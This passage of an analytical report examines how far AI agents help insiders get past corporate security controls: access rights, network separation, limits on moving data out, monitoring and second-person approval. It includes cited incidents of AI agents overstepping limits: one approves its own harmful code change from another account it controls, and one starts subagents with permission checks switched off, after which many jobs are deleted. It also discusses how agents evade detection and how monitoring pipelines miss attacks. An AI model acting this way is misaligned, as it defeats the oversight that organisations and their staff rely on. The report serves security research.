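AISI's engineers could follow the path but found it unintuitive, and they thought a routine review would probably not have revealed it. Their judgement is the best available indication of what would have happened without AI, but it is untested, since nobody spent two weeks looking for the flaw without a model. AISI also doesn't report how many runs failed, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

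The exercise avoids two weaknesses of the competition studies. The flaw was a real mistake rather than a planted one, and the agent started with about the access an engineer has. However, specialists in AI and security set up the agent and chose its goals. An ordinary engineer might do this less well, although commercial coding agents were good enough when a person directed the model.

The staging version had the same detection systems as the real one. A basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other identities and unexpected network traffic. AISI doesn't say whether the alerts covered the five-step attack or would have come in time to stop it. The unusual traffic may also have been easier to spot in staging than among the normal activity of real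 users.

### How close the measured tasks come to each control

Internal security controls work in different ways, and the studies cover some much better than others.

| Control | Closest measured task | Who attempted it |
|---|---|---|
| Access rights | Crossing permission boundaries on AISI's platform | Agents that specialists had set up |
| Network separation | Moving from an outer zone to internal machines in Yu and colleagues' study | Experienced testers, with and without an agent |
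| Limits on moving data out | None in the studies of people with AI | – |
| Logging and detection | Irregular's tests of evasion, and the alerts in AISI's exercise | Agents |
| Approval by a second person | None | – |

The evidence about access rights has changed most since 2024. In Meta's test, no novice gained administrator rights on an easy practice machine, with or without a chatbot. AISI's agent gained more access than a researcher's rights allowed on a working platform. The difference could come from the model, the agent or the target, but a company would be unwise to assume that its permissions are safe because its engineers don't know how to attack them.

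In Yu and colleagues' study, many more testers reached internal machines with an AI agent than without one, which is some evidence that agents help attackers get past network separation. But the testers were experienced in this work and started from outside the network. An engineer is already on an internal network and would want to reach a more restricted one.

A CTF player who can read a short flag has finished, but an insider who can read a large file still has to get it out of the building or off the network. Limits on data transfer can slow this down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists such limits among the protections for its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which take up several terabytes. A two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second, but more than 18 days at a hundredth of that speed. Hacking skill doesn't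 speed up the copy unless it gets around the limit. The same limit does little to protect a password or a short document.

Most tests of detection have involved agents working alone, and those by Irregular and by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggest that agents still have trouble avoiding detection. But an alert is useful only if someone recognises what it means. Anthropic used a model to check its employees' coding agents for harmful actions. In tests, the model caught 91% of 187 artificial attack scenarios. In real use, it flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Other models filtered and summarised these cases, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

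Anthropic had tested the model that raised the flags but not the one that filtered them. If the filter kept 80% of the real attacks flagged and the researcher recognised 70% of those, the whole system would catch only 51% of attacks (0.91 × 0.8 × 0.7). The 80% and 70% are invented, but they show how the system can miss many attacks even when the first model flags most of them. The monitor was designed to catch misbehaving models, not malicious staff. It might catch an employee who used the company's own agent for an attack, but not one who used a different agent elsewhere.

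No study has tested whether AI helps a novice get past a colleague whose approval they need. An engineer would have to deceive the colleague, persuade them to help, or avoid the approval process. AI might help the engineer give a convincing explanation, but success at finding software flaws is weak evidence of how well AI would help with any of these.

An incident in another of the institute's tests comes somewhat closer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's second risk report, describes an agent that proposed a harmful change to a real open-source project and approved it from another account it controlled. This was one of 10 runs, out of 122, in which models acted against real targets on the internet. A second approval protects against this kind of deception only if it comes from a second person. Anyone can open several accounts on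 a public site, but a company can tie each account to a different employee.

The second person also has to pay attention. Anthropic found that employees reviewing their coding agents' commands seemed poor at catching harmful ones, even when the disguise was simple, probably because nearly all the commands they saw were harmless. Someone who approves dozens of honest requests from colleagues every week may become careless in the same way.

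### A design that could test engineers directly

The GAMBiT project studied the behaviour and biases of skilled attackers, not the effect of AI, but researchers could adapt its design. In each of three experiments between July 2024 and March 2025, 19 or 20 people spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated company network, with goals such as finding targets and taking data out. Its researchers recorded the attackers' commands, keystrokes, notes and network traffic, along with alerts from an intrusion detection system.

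In a version for insiders, researchers could recruit software engineers with no hacking experience, give them ordinary employee accounts and some time to learn the systems, and then randomly choose half of them to work with an agent. A security team would watch the network and could lock an account or question its owner. The main result would be how far each engineer got before the team stopped them.

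By the formula given earlier, about 17 engineers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 10% to 50%. That is fewer people than took part in any two of GAMBiT's experiments combined. Detecting a smaller effect would take many more, and a two-day exercise couldn't show what someone might do over several months. But the exercise would test logging, limits on moving data and a real response, which the existing studies with AI have mostly left out.

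### Uplift tests as evidence about staff

This question matters particularly to AI developers because their employees often use models before the public can, sometimes without the usual safety restrictions. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for reports on the risks of such use. The format is meant to satisfy laws in California and New York as well as the European Union's code of practice, but it goes further than they require in several respects.

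Delaney and colleagues ask developers to consider an insider's means, motive and opportunity. Means include the person's own skills and resources plus any help from the company's models. A developer could therefore support its case for using a model internally by running a controlled experiment and finding that the model adds little to what public models already offer. Because such experiments take a long time, Delaney and colleagues would require them only after a major advance in capability. Evidence about motive includes background checks and past security violations, and evidence about opportunity includes access rights, monitoring and penetration tests that simulate an insider.

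The comparison with public models is a reasonable way to decide whether an internal model adds risk, but it doesn't show whether a company's controls are good enough. Suppose an engineer has a 10% chance of getting past a control unaided, 60% with a public agent and 62% with an internal one. The internal model adds only 2 percentage points to the public agent's 60%, but the control is much weaker than it was before agents existed.

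The proposed experiments also measure help with developing biological, chemical or cyber weapons, which is different from getting around an employer's controls. The simulated insider attacks would be better evidence of how much AI helps with the latter. Delaney and colleagues warn that safety arguments based on a lack of means are the most likely to weaken as models improve. Since agents can now do much of the technical work, a company has little reason to treat its engineers' inexperience as lasting protection.

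### Anthropic's exclusion of "sophisticated insiders"

In its February report, Anthropic says that its ASL-3 security standard for model weights covers most attackers without state backing and "unsophisticated insiders". The standard excludes sophisticated insiders because defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

A footnote in the report defines sophisticated insiders by access rather than skill, as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. By this definition, an engineer who knows nothing about hacking counts as sophisticated if the job comes with such access. Another passage lists sophisticated insiders and people with persistent access as if they were separate groups, so the wording isn't entirely consistent.

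The exclusion therefore does not imply that AI has given ordinary staff an expert's abilities. Evidence about uplift matters more for the employees the standard does cover, because the company relies on its controls to keep them from gaining access they lack.

Until May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people working for or under pressure from a government. It then extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. In the policy text quoted in a critical forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Anthropic still includes internal employees among the attackers in scope and promises "robust controls to mitigate basic insider risk".

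Sophisticated insiders remained out of scope in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, and Anthropic said that no leading AI developer could yet defend against them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, does recommend a much higher standard for the whole industry. Once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, developers should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, would not become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard on its own, but it plans to collect logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by both people and models.

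Anthropic's monitoring was still far from complete in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee whose AI use was not logged and who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. The company learned of this from the missing jobs, not from its monitoring. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The employee apparently had no bad intentions and needed no hacking skill to get around a control.

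Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its leading models. It also describes a wider security effort that began in April and temporarily took about 150 product engineers off their usual work. Fewer accounts now have standing access to model weights or customer data, and computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default. Anthropic made these changes mainly because its models might break out of its systems or attackers might use AI against it. The changes should also make things harder for an insider, however much technical help an agent provides.
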